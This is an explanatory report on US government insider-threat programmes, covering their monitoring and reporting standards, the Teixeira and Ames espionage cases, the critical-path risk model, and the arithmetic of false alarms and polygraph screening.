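| Senior official | 7 | A named official runs the programme, writes its policy, reports to the agency head every year and arranges oversight reviews |
| Programme staff | 5 | Staff learn counterintelligence, response procedures, data handling, privacy law and when to call in investigators |
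| Employee training | 3 | Cleared employees take awareness training within 30 days and then every year, and have a secure way to report concerns online |
| Access to information | 4 | Security, personnel and network offices give the programme their records and refer concerns to it |
| User activity monitoring | 4 | The agency monitors its classified networks, protects the results and tells users about the monitoring |
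| Integration, analysis and response | 3 | A central team combines the information, follows written procedures and documents every case |

The Task Force expects the senior official to be similar in rank to the heads of other offices, because the official has to negotiate with them for records. Most agencies appoint one person, often the executive who already runs security or counterintelligence. People from outside the programme must review whether it complies with the law and protects privacy.

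A small agency's programme may have one full-time manager and a working group of people with other jobs, while a large agency's may have dozens of staff. The Task Force requires training in five subjects but sets no curriculum or minimum hours. One of the five is Section 811 of a 1994 law, which requires an agency to tell the FBI immediately if classified information may have gone to a foreign power.

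Employee training exists because colleagues often notice something and keep quiet. In past espionage cases, some came forward only after the arrest. The Task Force lists several reasons: they thought the behaviour was unimportant, didn't know how to report it, or didn't want people to call them a "snitch". The government's ready-made awareness course takes about 30 minutes, which is enough to explain how to report a concern but probably won't make someone willing to report a friend.

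The standards on access to information give the programme access to polygraph reports, payroll files and disciplinary records, as well as background investigations, travel reports and financial disclosures. The Task Force's list of useful personnel records also includes mental-health records and equal-opportunity complaints. Staff may decide not to make a discrimination complaint if they know that security analysts could read it. The Task Force tells agencies to restrict the most sensitive records to trained staff who need them, and not to use the programme against whistleblowers. But employees can't check whether their agency follows that advice, so they depend on the outside reviewers.

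### Monitoring what users do

User activity monitoring is the most intrusive part of a programme. The government defines it as the technical ability to watch and record anything an individual does, at any time, on any device that handles government information.

The minimum standards require agencies to monitor all classified networks. The Task Force applies this to every computer on those networks and to classified computers that aren't connected to any network. The monitoring covers contractors and soldiers as well as civil servants. Agencies are also allowed to monitor their unclassified networks, and some do.

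The software must be able to record keystrokes, take screenshots, keep the full content of emails and chats, and track files. Programme staff also write triggers, rules that produce an alert when a user does something unusual. Ordinary audit logs, which record events such as logins, deletions and print jobs, don't meet the standard on their own because they don't capture what a user typed or saw.

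Only authorised programme staff may look at the results, and most agencies make them sign non-disclosure agreements. Some agencies also have supervisors, colleagues or outsiders check what the analysts look at. The Task Force advises against sharing the detailed triggers with the information-technology department, even though that department installs the software. The department has the most administrators, who need closer monitoring than other users because of their wide access.

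Every cleared employee must sign an agreement accepting that the agency may use monitoring results against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. A banner on the network repeats the warning. The Task Force suggests telling staff that programmes monitor "anomalous behavior" rather than people, but this is hard to reconcile with the definition of monitoring. It would be more accurate to tell them that the software can record anyone on the network and that analysts should look closely only when they have a reason.

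Many agencies use classified networks that another agency runs. The provider monitors the network, and a written agreement sets out how it will report suspicious activity to the employing agency. The provider can see that someone opened 300 files on Balkan politics, but only the employing agency knows whether the person's job involves Balkan politics.

### How a hub handles a report

Agencies usually bring the information together in a hub, a central team with access to security, personnel, network and counterintelligence records. Suppose an engineer copies 400 design files to a portable drive on a Sunday night, which triggers an alert. A well-run hub would handle the alert roughly as follows.

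1. An analyst checks that the alert is genuine and finds out exactly what the engineer copied.
2. The hub gathers other records. Personnel files show whether she has resigned or recently faced discipline. Security files show past violations and foreign travel. Door records show whether she was in the building, and network logs show whether she has done this before.
3. Lawyers and privacy officials advise on whether the facts justify a formal inquiry and how to run one without spoiling evidence for a possible prosecution. They also consider whether she might be a whistleblower making a lawful disclosure. If the hub wants especially sensitive records, such as an inspector general's file, the senior official may have to request them.
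4. Hub staff or trained investigators make inquiries, for example by asking her supervisor about the work.
5. The hub closes the case or refers it. If the supervisor had asked her to take the files to a test site with no network connection, the hub records that and closes the case. If she broke a rule through carelessness, the security office can deal with it. If she is in personal difficulty, the hub may refer her to the employee assistance service. If there are signs that the files went to a foreign government, the agency must tell the FBI at once, even if its own inquiry is unfinished.

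A hub is useful because it can combine facts that mean little separately. The network office might see an employee copying files, and the personnel office might know that she has just resigned to join a competitor, but neither would normally tell the other. Personnel records can also clear someone quickly, for instance by showing that she has just moved to a job that requires the files. The next section covers how to judge which combinations of behaviour deserve concern.

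None of this requires advanced technology. A small agency can meet the standard with a working group whose members bring paper files to a meeting. Whatever its method, the agency must document each case and what it did in response, so that reviewers can later find any unresolved cases.

### Contractors

Companies with cleared staff have had to run their own insider-threat programmes since May 2016. DCSA's *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, a notice from before the rule took effect, listed the planned duties: appointing a cleared senior official, training staff, monitoring network activity and assessing the company's own programme. Aaron Alexis's employer kept its worries about him from the government in 2013, almost three years before this requirement.

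A contractor's employee may work in a government building, on a government network, but report to a manager at a private company. The Task Force tells agencies to settle who monitors such a person, who combines the information and who responds, but gives no standard answer. If nobody settles these questions, the company and the agency may each assume that the other is monitoring the employee.

### Voluntary guidance

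In November 2018 the Task Force published a Maturity Framework for agencies that want to go beyond the minimum. It is based on capability maturity models, which companies use to judge how well developed their processes are. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the Task Force decided against adding more standards because agencies differ too much for one set of rules. Each agency instead chooses the elements that suit its work, and can adopt some before it meets all 26 standards. The drawback is that an agency can choose the easiest elements and still describe its programme as maturing.

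CISA's advice is for a wider audience, including private companies that run critical infrastructure. In January 2026 it published an infographic on setting up an insider threat management team, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource*. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes its four phases:

- Planning means defining the team's purpose, identifying what most needs protection, deciding how much risk to accept, and setting up ways to report concerns.
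- Organising means making employees aware of the problem and encouraging them to report it.
- Executing means running mandatory training, combining information and setting up an analysis hub.
- Maintaining means updating the team's training and policies as the business and its threats change.

CISA suggests drawing the team from personnel, legal, security, IT and operations staff, with outside help from police or mental-health professionals. A federal hub has much the same mix. A company without its own psychologist or investigator can arrange outside help before a crisis.

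Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA's September 2026 revision of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* added case studies and advice on remote work, access control, visitor screening and employees who leave on bad terms. Such employees are a risk because they may still have working passwords, a grievance and little to lose. The new material on AI is about its use to manipulate or deceive.

Britain's NPSA also advises organisations rather than setting binding rules. It recommends first assessing the risk of each role, so that employers concentrate checks and monitoring on the posts where an insider could do the most damage. It also recommends making someone at board level accountable for insider risk, and pays close attention to management and workplace culture. The American standards are easier to audit, because an inspector can quickly check whether a policy or signed agreement exists.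 NPSA's approach deals more directly with bad management, one of the causes of insider acts it has identified, but how well a manager treats staff is much harder to measure.

### Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira's case shows what can happen when warnings don't reach the hub. He was an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained classified computer systems at a base on Cape Cod. He had held a Top Secret clearance with SCI access since June 2021. The FBI believes he began posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, as early as February 2022. At first he posted rewritten text, and from about January 2023, photographs of documents. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

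The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four incidents that colleagues noticed before the arrest.

| Date | What colleagues noticed | What the unit did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret sites | Someone told his supervisor, but nobody wrote it down |
| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing intelligence and writing on a sticky note | They told him to shred the note but never checked that he had, wrote a memo, and ordered him to stop research he didn't need for his job |
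| 25 October 2022 | At a briefing he asked very detailed questions and cited what seemed to be Top Secret information | They ordered him to stop his "deep dives" and wrote a second memo |
| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | They wrote a third memo, and squadron leaders gave security officials a much milder account without the memos |

An airman's report should go to the wing's Information Protection Office, then to a liaison at the major command, who files it with the Air Force's hub. The wing's security officials never got an accurate account, so they took no further action. The Inspector General concluded that three people intentionally failed to report what they knew they had a duty to report. Some in the unit feared security officials might "overreact".

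Other problems made it easier not to report concerns. Air Force and Defense Department rules were inconsistent about where to send a report, and some members wrongly thought that telling a supervisor was enough. Formal discipline for airmen on federal duty required coordination with a squadron near Washington, which caused delays, so supervisors sometimes wrote informal memos instead. The unit had also encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered. This made it harder to tell a maintenance technician that he did not need to read intelligence for his job.

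Teixeira's background investigation had found some negative information, though not enough to deny him a clearance. DCSA doesn't routinely share such details with a person's unit. The Inspector General thought Teixeira's supervisors might have acted faster if they had known.

They didn't know that he was posting classified material, as CBS News (2023) reported, and may have seen only a curious young man who ignored instructions. This is why reports should go to a hub, which could have compared the four incidents with his background file and his network activity.

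The Inspector General estimated that proper reporting would have shortened the leak by several months. Reporting would not have prevented it, because Teixeira had apparently been posting for about five months before anyone noticed the first incident. Catching him earlier would have required monitoring what he opened and printed, or limiting it more tightly. At night he was often one of three people in the building, sometimes working alone for hours, and the unit had no controls for monitoring print jobs.

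The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and relieved the wing's commander, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023). It also took the intelligence group off its mission. These penalties give other units a strong reason to report, but they could also lead supervisors to report every minor oddity and overload the hub with weak cases. They do little to ease supervisors' fear that a report will bring an overreaction. Supervisors are more likely to report a 20-year-old if they have seen earlier reports handled proportionately.

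### Reports that stop at the hub

After the Navy Yard shooting, the Department of Defense created the DoD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC), which is part of DCSA, to collect and analyse cases from across the department. Since 2016, each military service and defence agency has had to use its own hub to report to DITMAC any incident that meets at least one of 13 thresholds. Reportable incidents include violent acts, sexual assault, terrorism, questionable allegiance and unauthorised disclosure of classified information.

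The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) tested whether this was happening at five hubs: the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Defense Logistics Agency and Defense Health Agency. Of the 215 incidents auditors reviewed, 200 met the criteria for reporting. The hubs had reported 115 of those and left out 85. When they did report, they took from one day to more than two years.

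The auditors blamed the under secretary responsible for the programme, who had set no deadlines and had no process for checking that hubs reported. These problems are easier to fix than those in Teixeira's unit, because nobody has to overcome a fear of getting a colleague into trouble. The department agreed to set deadlines and start checking. The NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites, disagreed with the auditors' recommendations to review their past incidents and report any that qualified.

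A missing report matters most when someone moves between organisations. If a sailor leaves the Navy under suspicion and takes a civilian job with the Army, DITMAC is the obvious body to make the connection, but it can do so only if the Navy's hub has reported him.

### What compliance shows

Audits have repeatedly found that agencies had not fully met the standards. In 2015 GAO reported that the defence organisations it reviewed had begun to adopt them, while the DoD Inspector General (2015) found that the military services did not yet fully comply with those on user activity monitoring.

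The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, had still not met seven of the 26 standards more than eight years after starting its programme, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023). The department did not require annual awareness training, could not verify who had completed the training, and had not produced an annual report since the one for 2017. It did not monitor all its classified networks, and officials could not say how many stand-alone classified networks it had. The other three unmet standards concerned oversight reviews, access to sensitive records and privacy training for programme staff.

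GAO traced much of this to divided responsibility. The senior official worked in the security office, but the hub belonged to the counterintelligence office, which reported separately to the Secretary of Energy. The department had also not identified what the programme needed, and its budget had no dedicated money for the contractors who run its weapons sites. A NASA team the department was paying for technical help ended its review in 2021 because so little had changed.

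By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations. It closed four largely because of a December 2024 departmental order that put the hub under the senior official and gave contractors clearer duties. The order is an improvement, but it only shows what officials have told people to do. GAO is still waiting to see whether the programme gets the resources to meet the standards.

An agency that meets all 26 standards may still not be good at finding dangerous insiders. The standards cover whether it has a policy, trained staff, monitoring software and written procedures. None sets a target for how many harmful insiders a programme should catch, which would be hard to do because nobody knows how many go undetected. An agency could also meet the training standard with a course its staff ignore. When inspectors asked 199 members of Teixeira's wing about security training, 80 per cent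 called it ineffective.

The same inspectors rated the wing's intelligence-oversight programme, which checks whether intelligence work follows the law, "in compliance". Yet many members of the intelligence group had not completed the training, and supervisors did not help people report possible violations.

Exercises would be a better test. The Task Force notes that many programmes already rehearse their response procedures, but those rehearsals can begin after the hub has received a report. An agency could instead have a volunteer in an ordinary unit behave as Teixeira did and measure how long it takes for a report to reach the hub.

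## Assessing a person whose behaviour raises concern

After a hub gathers the records on someone, its staff have to judge what the records mean. CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* calls this step assessment and places it between detecting a possible threat and managing it. The signs, which analysts call indicators, are usually ambiguous. They are behaviours or events that analysts think make it more likely that a person is, or will become, a harmful insider.

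### Signs and their innocent explanations

Most indicators fall into one of four groups.

| Group | Examples | Who may notice | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal circumstances | Sudden debt or wealth, heavy drinking, divorce | Colleagues, vetting staff | Illness, bereavement, an inheritance |
| Conduct at work | Angry disputes, absences, broken rules | Managers, personnel office | A bad manager, too much work |
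| Foreign contact | Unreported travel or relationships | Security and counterintelligence offices | Family abroad, a forgotten form |
| Handling of information or systems | Copying files unrelated to the job, taking papers home | Network monitors, colleagues | A new assignment, a deadline |

The last group is closest to the harm. A divorce is much weaker evidence because it shows only that someone may be under strain.

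### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, sets out the best-known way of ordering such signs. Eric Shaw, a clinical psychologist, and Laura Sellers concluded from cases of espionage, sabotage and workplace violence that risk tends to build up in four stages.

The path begins with personal predispositions, the problems people bring to the job. These include psychiatric or medical conditions that affect judgement (such as alcoholism), difficulty getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, ties to people with hostile interests, and unusual travel. John Walker, a Navy radioman who later ran a spy ring for the Soviet Union, had been arrested in 1955 for burgling a petrol station, and a judge let him choose between jail and the military.

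Stressors come next, and can be personal, professional or financial. Shaw and Sellers include welcome changes, such as new responsibilities, if adjusting to them takes effort. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian convicted of espionage, said he did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer. His mother had died suddenly about a year before the diagnosis.

Under pressure, a vulnerable person may start to show concerning behaviours, which supervisors and colleagues can see. Examples are arguments, unauthorised absences, security violations and unreported foreign trips. Any predisposition that shows itself during employment also counts as a concerning behaviour. For example, heavy drinking is a predisposition if it happens before someone joins and a concerning behaviour if it happens afterwards.

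The final stage is a problematic response by the organisation. Managers may ignore the behaviour or look into it too superficially, as when the Army took away Chelsea Manning's weapon after a violent episode but let her keep her access to classified networks. They can also be too harsh. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and several years later he hacked its systems. He blamed the hack on the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

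A hostile act usually takes preparation, which other people often notice. A study of insider attacks on banks and other financial firms found that the planning was noticeable in 37 per cent of cases. In 31 per cent, someone else, most often a co-worker, had specific information about the insider's plans or activities. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, a later account from a British research centre, extends the critical pathway model with "crime scripts", the typical steps insiders take to carry out their acts.

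Shaw and Sellers say that very few employees show all the factors, and that good management can take someone off the path at any stage. They describe the science of determining security risks as in its infancy. Yet they also write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". Case files can't support a claim that strong, because an investigator who already knows that someone is a spy can find something odd in almost any life. Ana Montes, for example, was a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, and Shaw and Sellers count the summers she spent with her family in Puerto Rico among her risk factors. Puerto Rico is American territory, and plenty of loyal officials have family there.

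### Sabotage, theft and espionage

CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has used case files to model how particular insider crimes develop. Its researchers found that computer sabotage often starts with an unmet expectation. For example, an administrator who has had unrestricted control of a network gets a new manager who limits it. He becomes resentful and difficult, the manager disciplines him, and the discipline makes him more resentful. He then creates a secret account or plants destructive code, and uses it after he leaves.

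This pattern makes dismissal dangerous, though estimates of the danger vary. Shaw and Sellers attribute more than 80 per cent of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems to dismissed employees. A 2005 study of 49 such attacks by CERT and the US Secret Service found that only 59 per cent of the attackers were former employees, including those who had resigned. Either figure justifies checking an administrator's accounts before telling him that he has lost his job.

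People who steal designs or source code often behave differently, and they need not be visibly unhappy. CERT describes two patterns. The "entitled independent" takes work that he helped produce and regards as his own, commonly around the time he leaves for another job. The "ambitious leader" recruits colleagues and plans to take enough material to start or supply a competitor. A hub that looks mainly for angry employees could miss a popular engineer copying the company's designs in his last month, so unusual copying before a resignation is a better sign of such theft than mood.

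CERT researchers compared espionage with sabotage in 2006 and found that in both, many offenders had earlier personal problems and went through stressful events, colleagues could see worrying behaviour, and employers overlooked broken rules. The main practical difference is that a saboteur's damage soon becomes obvious, while a spy tries to keep the job and avoid notice for years.

Shaw and Sellers report a later analysis of cases from a database that CERT built with the Defense Intelligence Agency. It found that 92 per cent of the insiders had at least one negative event at work before they gave a foreign government protected information. But such events included a poor performance review, a stressful workplace and trouble with other people, and most employees who have worked anywhere for a few years could report at least one of those.

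### Americans who spied

The most complete public figures on American spies come from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research centre that has kept a database of cases since 1987, mostly from open sources. Its first report, in 1992, covered 117 people. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 and groups them by when they began spying.

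| Began spying | Money was a motive | Committed classic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 41% | 94% |
| 1980–1989 | 45% | 95% |
| 1990–2015 | 28% | 78% |

Classic espionage means giving a foreign government protected national-security information, which is usually classified. The remaining cases involved leaks, acting as a foreign government's agent, illegal exports or theft of trade secrets.

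Money was still the most common motive among the 67 people who began after 1989, but divided loyalties came close behind at 22 per cent. Disgruntlement and a wish to please someone were nearly tied for third place. Sixty-eight per cent of the group received no payment, partly because the authorities caught a quarter of the group before they passed on anything. Still, a hub that relied on unexplained wealth as a warning sign would have missed most of these people.

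About 60 per cent of the recent group volunteered to spy. Family or friends recruited 40 per cent of the rest, and foreign intelligence services recruited the others. However, foreign ties are a poor way to identify spies. *The Changing Face*, a Secrecy News article on the 2008 study, noted that 65 per cent of American spies were still native-born despite the growth in divided loyalties.

The apparent change in motives may partly reflect which offences count as espionage. A leaker who wants to expose wrongdoing and an exporter who sells restricted parts have little in common with each other, or with Walker. Totals depend even more on definitions. The Cato Institute's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* counted 1,485 spies on American soil from 1990 to 2019, including commercial spies and foreigners. That is more than 20 times Herbig's figure for a similar period.

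### Aldrich Ames on the critical path

Aldrich Ames showed most of the signs in the critical-path model, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) traces who knew about each one.

Ames's predispositions were visible early. His father had also worked for the CIA and had a serious drinking problem. Police arrested Ames for drunkenness in 1962, soon after he joined the agency full time, and for reckless driving in 1965. Before he trained as an operations officer, whose job is to recruit and handle foreign agents, a CIA psychological assessment placed him near the bottom of the range for that work. The agency could have kept him in a headquarters job, where he later did well. But nothing in his record at the time pointed to disloyalty, and a fair assessor would probably have expected him to become a mediocre recruiter rather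 than a spy.

In the 1970s, security staff twice wrote memos about his drunkenness at Christmas parties, but apparently never told his supervisors. In 1976 he left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train, and seems to have received only a verbal reprimand. In Mexico City in the early 1980s, he had a drunken argument with a Cuban official at an embassy reception, and after a traffic accident he was too drunk to recognise the American officer sent to help him.

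A supervisor in Mexico asked headquarters to assess Ames for alcohol abuse. Ames got one counselling session, and the medical office didn't have the security office's records. His next supervisors didn't know about the problem. In September 1983 they put him in charge of a Soviet counterintelligence branch, where he could learn about every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers. Anyone who had read his security, medical and personnel records together would have had good reason to insist on treatment and a less sensitive post.

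The stressor that mattered most came after all this, although the model puts stressors before concerning behaviours. Ames separated from his first wife in October 1983 and agreed to pay her $12,600 over time and take on $33,350 of debts. He later said that money worries first made him think about spying in the winter of 1984–85. The CIA knew that he planned to marry Rosario Casas, a Colombian who had been one of its paid sources, but the Senate committee gives no sign that anyone at the agency knew how anxious he was about money.

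The CIA then missed its best chance by leaving Ames in his job. Its counterintelligence staff had recommended moving him to a less sensitive one because of the planned marriage, and the head of operations had accepted the advice. In April 1985 Ames offered the Soviet embassy information for $50,000. On 13 June he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. A transfer that spring would have kept later documents from him, but he would still have remembered the names he already knew. Ten sources were eventually executed because of what he gave away.

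More signs appeared after Ames began spying. He stopped filing proper reports of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI asked for them two or three times, but nobody told his immediate supervisors that they were missing. One supervisor recalled that Ames was drunk about three times a week in Rome, where he worked from 1986 to 1989. A subordinate there searched the office database and concluded that Ames was hiding some of his Soviet contacts, but she told no senior manager. The station's security officer reported his spending and drinking to the senior CIA officer there. Ames had encouraged people to believe that his wife's family was rich, and nobody in Rome checked.

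In November 1989 a colleague who knew that the family wasn't wealthy reported Ames. An investigator found no mortgage on Ames's house and, in January 1990, learned of three large currency transactions. The investigator then left for a two-month course, and other leads took up his time when he returned. Nobody took over the case. The CIA already had legal authority to obtain Ames's bank records but didn't use it until 1992.

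When investigators interviewed Ames's co-workers in 1991, one said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames were a spy, then took the remark back because he thought Ames didn't fit the profile. The security officer who reviewed the interviews saw no counterintelligence concern, and the polygraph examiner didn't have the interviews. Ames passed on his second attempt. That July, a CIA officer in Bogotá sent a report that wrongly supported the story about Ames's wife's money.

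The CIA's response was far too weak at every stage. Ames received no official reprimand in 31 years. Even after the 1989 report, the agency put him on a promotion panel, which let him see the personnel records of a whole grade of operations officers.

It is less clear that the critical path would have singled out Ames. In 1988 an investigator reviewed 90 people in another CIA office and found "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out. Investigators eventually caught Ames by starting with the betrayed cases. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 employees who had access to those cases and chose 29 for closer attention. Several members ranked Ames high because of his access and unexplained wealth. In August 1992 the team matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

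### Adding up points or making a judgement

Shaw and Sellers suggest that analysts could give each problem points and compare the total with those of known insiders. The model's developers have since built an index that adds up the items, mostly with equal weight, but counts recent stressors more heavily than old ones. A score helps two analysts treat the same facts alike. It also shows whether someone's problems are growing and helps a busy hub decide whose file to read first.

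An invented example shows the weakness of adding up points. One analyst is divorced, in debt, drinking heavily and quarrelling with her manager. Another has copied secret files to a private drive and failed to report a meeting with a foreign diplomat. At one point per problem, the first scores 4 and the second scores 2, yet the second case is much more urgent. Different weights would fix this example, but nobody has enough reliable data to set the weights for real cases.

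Psychologists who assess the risk of violence often use another method, structured professional judgement. The assessor works through a fixed list of factors drawn from research and records which are present. She then considers how much each matters in this case, what might keep the person from acting, what harm he could do and in what circumstances. Finally, she rates the risk as low, moderate or high and proposes a plan. She decides the rating by judgement rather than by adding up a score, so in the example she could rate the second analyst as high risk on two facts alone.

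In *Risk Assessment for Insider Threat*, Pressman argues for an evidence-based tool, the RAIT, to help security and intelligence analysts assess individuals. Like the RAIT, the whole-person concept that adjudicators use for clearances combines a fixed list with an overall judgement, but it is used to decide eligibility, not to forecast particular harms.

A good story can sway judgement. Senior officers in Rome saw the drinking and the spending, and accepted an explanation that a few inquiries could have disproved. Since the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1954, most research has found that simple formulas predict human behaviour at least as well as unaided experts do. But such formulas depend on large numbers of known outcomes, which insider-threat programmes don't have. Until they do, scores are better for ranking cases, and structured judgement is better for deciding what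 to do about a person. Shaw and Sellers similarly recommend their own model for detecting general risk, with more specific scales for dangers such as violence or theft.

### How good the evidence is

Most research on insiders, including the CPNI study of 2013, covers only people who were caught. Heavy drinkers and conspicuous spenders are presumably easier to catch, so case files may make insiders seem more troubled than they are. The critical-path model's developers acknowledge this problem and cite Montes as a spy who was discreet enough to escape notice.

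The other weakness is that researchers rarely compare insiders who betray their employer with loyal colleagues. A 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, which Shaw and Sellers cite, found that 20 had difficulties with alcohol. This suggests a link, but its size depends on how common such difficulties were among other people in the same jobs. Ames said that many colleagues in the CIA's operations directorate had much worse alcohol problems than his, and the Senate committee also thought alcohol abuse was widespread there. Similarly, about one American in ten has a personality disorder, and hardly any of them betray an employer. The next section estimates how many false alarms such common signs produce.

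In 2022 the developers of the critical-path model reported a pilot study comparing employees with no known problems, people referred for investigation, and confirmed insiders from past cases. The groups' average scores were 14.8, 27.0 and 51.7, respectively.

The order matches the model's prediction, and this is better evidence than another collection of spy cases. But the developers called the results preliminary and gave only averages, which don't show how many innocent people scored as high as the insiders. Investigators also examine a confirmed insider's life much more closely than an ordinary employee's, so they have more problems to count. If the scorers knew who was guilty, that could have raised the insiders' scores further. The developers' company also earns money from training people to use the model, which is another reason to want an independent test.

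Another approach is to test detection methods on people playing the part of insiders. *Analysis and Detection of Malicious Insiders* describes a six-month workshop that modelled insiders' motives, actions and observable traces, then tested prototype warning tools on a working network. The insiders were an analyst and two types of administrator, and the test measured how quickly and accurately the tools detected them. Researchers in such a test know who the insiders are, so the results include any the tools miss. However, these people aren't in debt or angry with their manager, so the test can assess only signs that appear on the network.

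The most convincing study would score employees and then follow them for years, without letting the scores influence who gets investigated. It would need thousands of employees, because so few people become spies or saboteurs.

### Starting a conversation

Practitioners have a reasonable reply to much of this criticism, which is that an indicator is a reason to start a conversation and not to accuse anyone. A manager who notices that an employee has begun drinking at lunch can ask what is wrong without suspecting him of espionage. The National Insider Threat Task Force tells agencies that staff must see the programme as fair and respectful of their reputations. If a false alarm leads only to an awkward talk, an indicator can be useful even when most of its alarms are false.

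A conversation may not reveal much, though. Ames expected someone to ask how he had paid for his house, and had a notarised letter ready that made the money look like a gift from his mother-in-law. Nobody ever asked, and his answer would have helped only if someone had checked it.

A false alarm can also harm the person suspected more than an awkward talk would. In 1988, a year before the report about Ames, a CIA employee reported that another colleague was spending far more than his salary could explain. The suspect had access to some of the betrayed cases and a history of trouble with polygraph tests. A year-long investigation found that the money came from a spouse's inheritance and that the case was unrelated to the lost sources. The CIA still removed the suspect from sensitive operations.

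## Working out how many alarms will be false

The CIA employee who lost sensitive work after the 1988 investigation was the subject of a false alarm. Any search for a few harmful insiders among many loyal staff will produce false alarms, usually far more than true ones. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many.

### Rare insiders and accurate tests

Four numbers describe how well a screening test works:

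- Sensitivity is the share of harmful people whom the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless people whom the test leaves alone. A test with a specificity of 99 per cent wrongly flags the other 1 per cent.
- The base rate is the share of the whole population who are harmful.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are harmful.

People often judge a test by its sensitivity and specificity, but an analyst who has just received an alert needs the positive predictive value. Bayes' formula, a basic rule of probability, gives it:

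Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose, for illustration, that a government has given security clearances to a million people and 100 of them are harmful. Its test catches 90 per cent of the harmful people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
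| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged people are harmful, which is 0.9 per cent, or about one in 112. Anyone who assumes that a flagged person is 99 per cent likely to be guilty because the test has 99 per cent specificity is committing the base-rate fallacy. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) credits Axelsson with pointing out this fallacy for alarms about computer intrusions.

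Making the test more sensitive would hardly help. Even if it caught all 100 harmful insiders, 99 per cent of its alarms would still be false. Raising its specificity to 99.9 per cent would help much more, because false alarms would fall to about 1,000 and roughly one in 12 flagged people would be harmful.

The common warning signs in the previous section are much weaker than this imaginary test. Suppose that alcohol problems are as common among the 100 insiders as among the convicted spies in the 2010 study, and that 10 per cent of loyal staff have them. Screening for them would flag about 83 insiders and 100,000 loyal staff, so fewer than one in 1,000 of those flagged would be harmful.

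Nobody knows the base rate, and it depends on the offence. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review, notes that telling secrets to a spouse is probably far more common than spying. It puts the rate of major security threats in American security agencies at "almost certainly far less than 1 percent". The rate for AI systems could be very different, as a later section explains.

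### Adding a second test

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the government gives the 10,089 flagged people another test of the same quality, and the two tests are independent. The second test flags 81 of the 90 harmful people and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. About 45 per cent of the people whom both tests flag are harmful. But 19 harmful people now go undetected instead of 10.

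Two tests are independent if a loyal person who fails the first is no more likely than any other loyal person to fail the second, and the same holds for harmful people. Real tests rarely meet this condition, because one innocent cause can set off both. An engineer who moves to an urgent new project may open unfamiliar files and work late at night, so tests for unusual file access and unusual hours would both flag her.

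If the second test wrongly flagged half of the people whom the first had wrongly flagged, about 5,000 false alarms would remain alongside 81 true ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the people who failed both tests would be harmful. Tests based on different evidence, such as network logs and bank records, are more likely to be independent, though a divorce could affect both.

An agency could instead investigate anyone who fails either test. If the tests were independent, it would catch 99 of the 100 insiders but also flag almost 20,000 loyal people.

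### What the polygraph can detect

Some agencies include a polygraph test in their screening. The polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying. Fear of being caught in a lie can change those responses, but so can an honest person's fear of failing the test.

The National Research Council called the evidence on the polygraph's accuracy "scanty and scientifically weak". It based its estimates on 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes, in which examiners asked about a specific incident. The tests distinguished lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". The Council thought these results overstated how well the polygraph works in practice, partly because people in a laboratory have little to lose.

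Screening is harder than investigating a crime because the questions are less specific. An honest employee knows whether they took a particular file home yesterday, but may not be sure what counts when an examiner asks whether they have ever revealed classified information. Only one field study directly tested accuracy in screening job applicants, and the Council considered it flawed.

The Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered better than anyone could expect from real screening. The index is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The Council then compared a strict threshold, which fails people on fairly weak signs of deception, with a lenient one.

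| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
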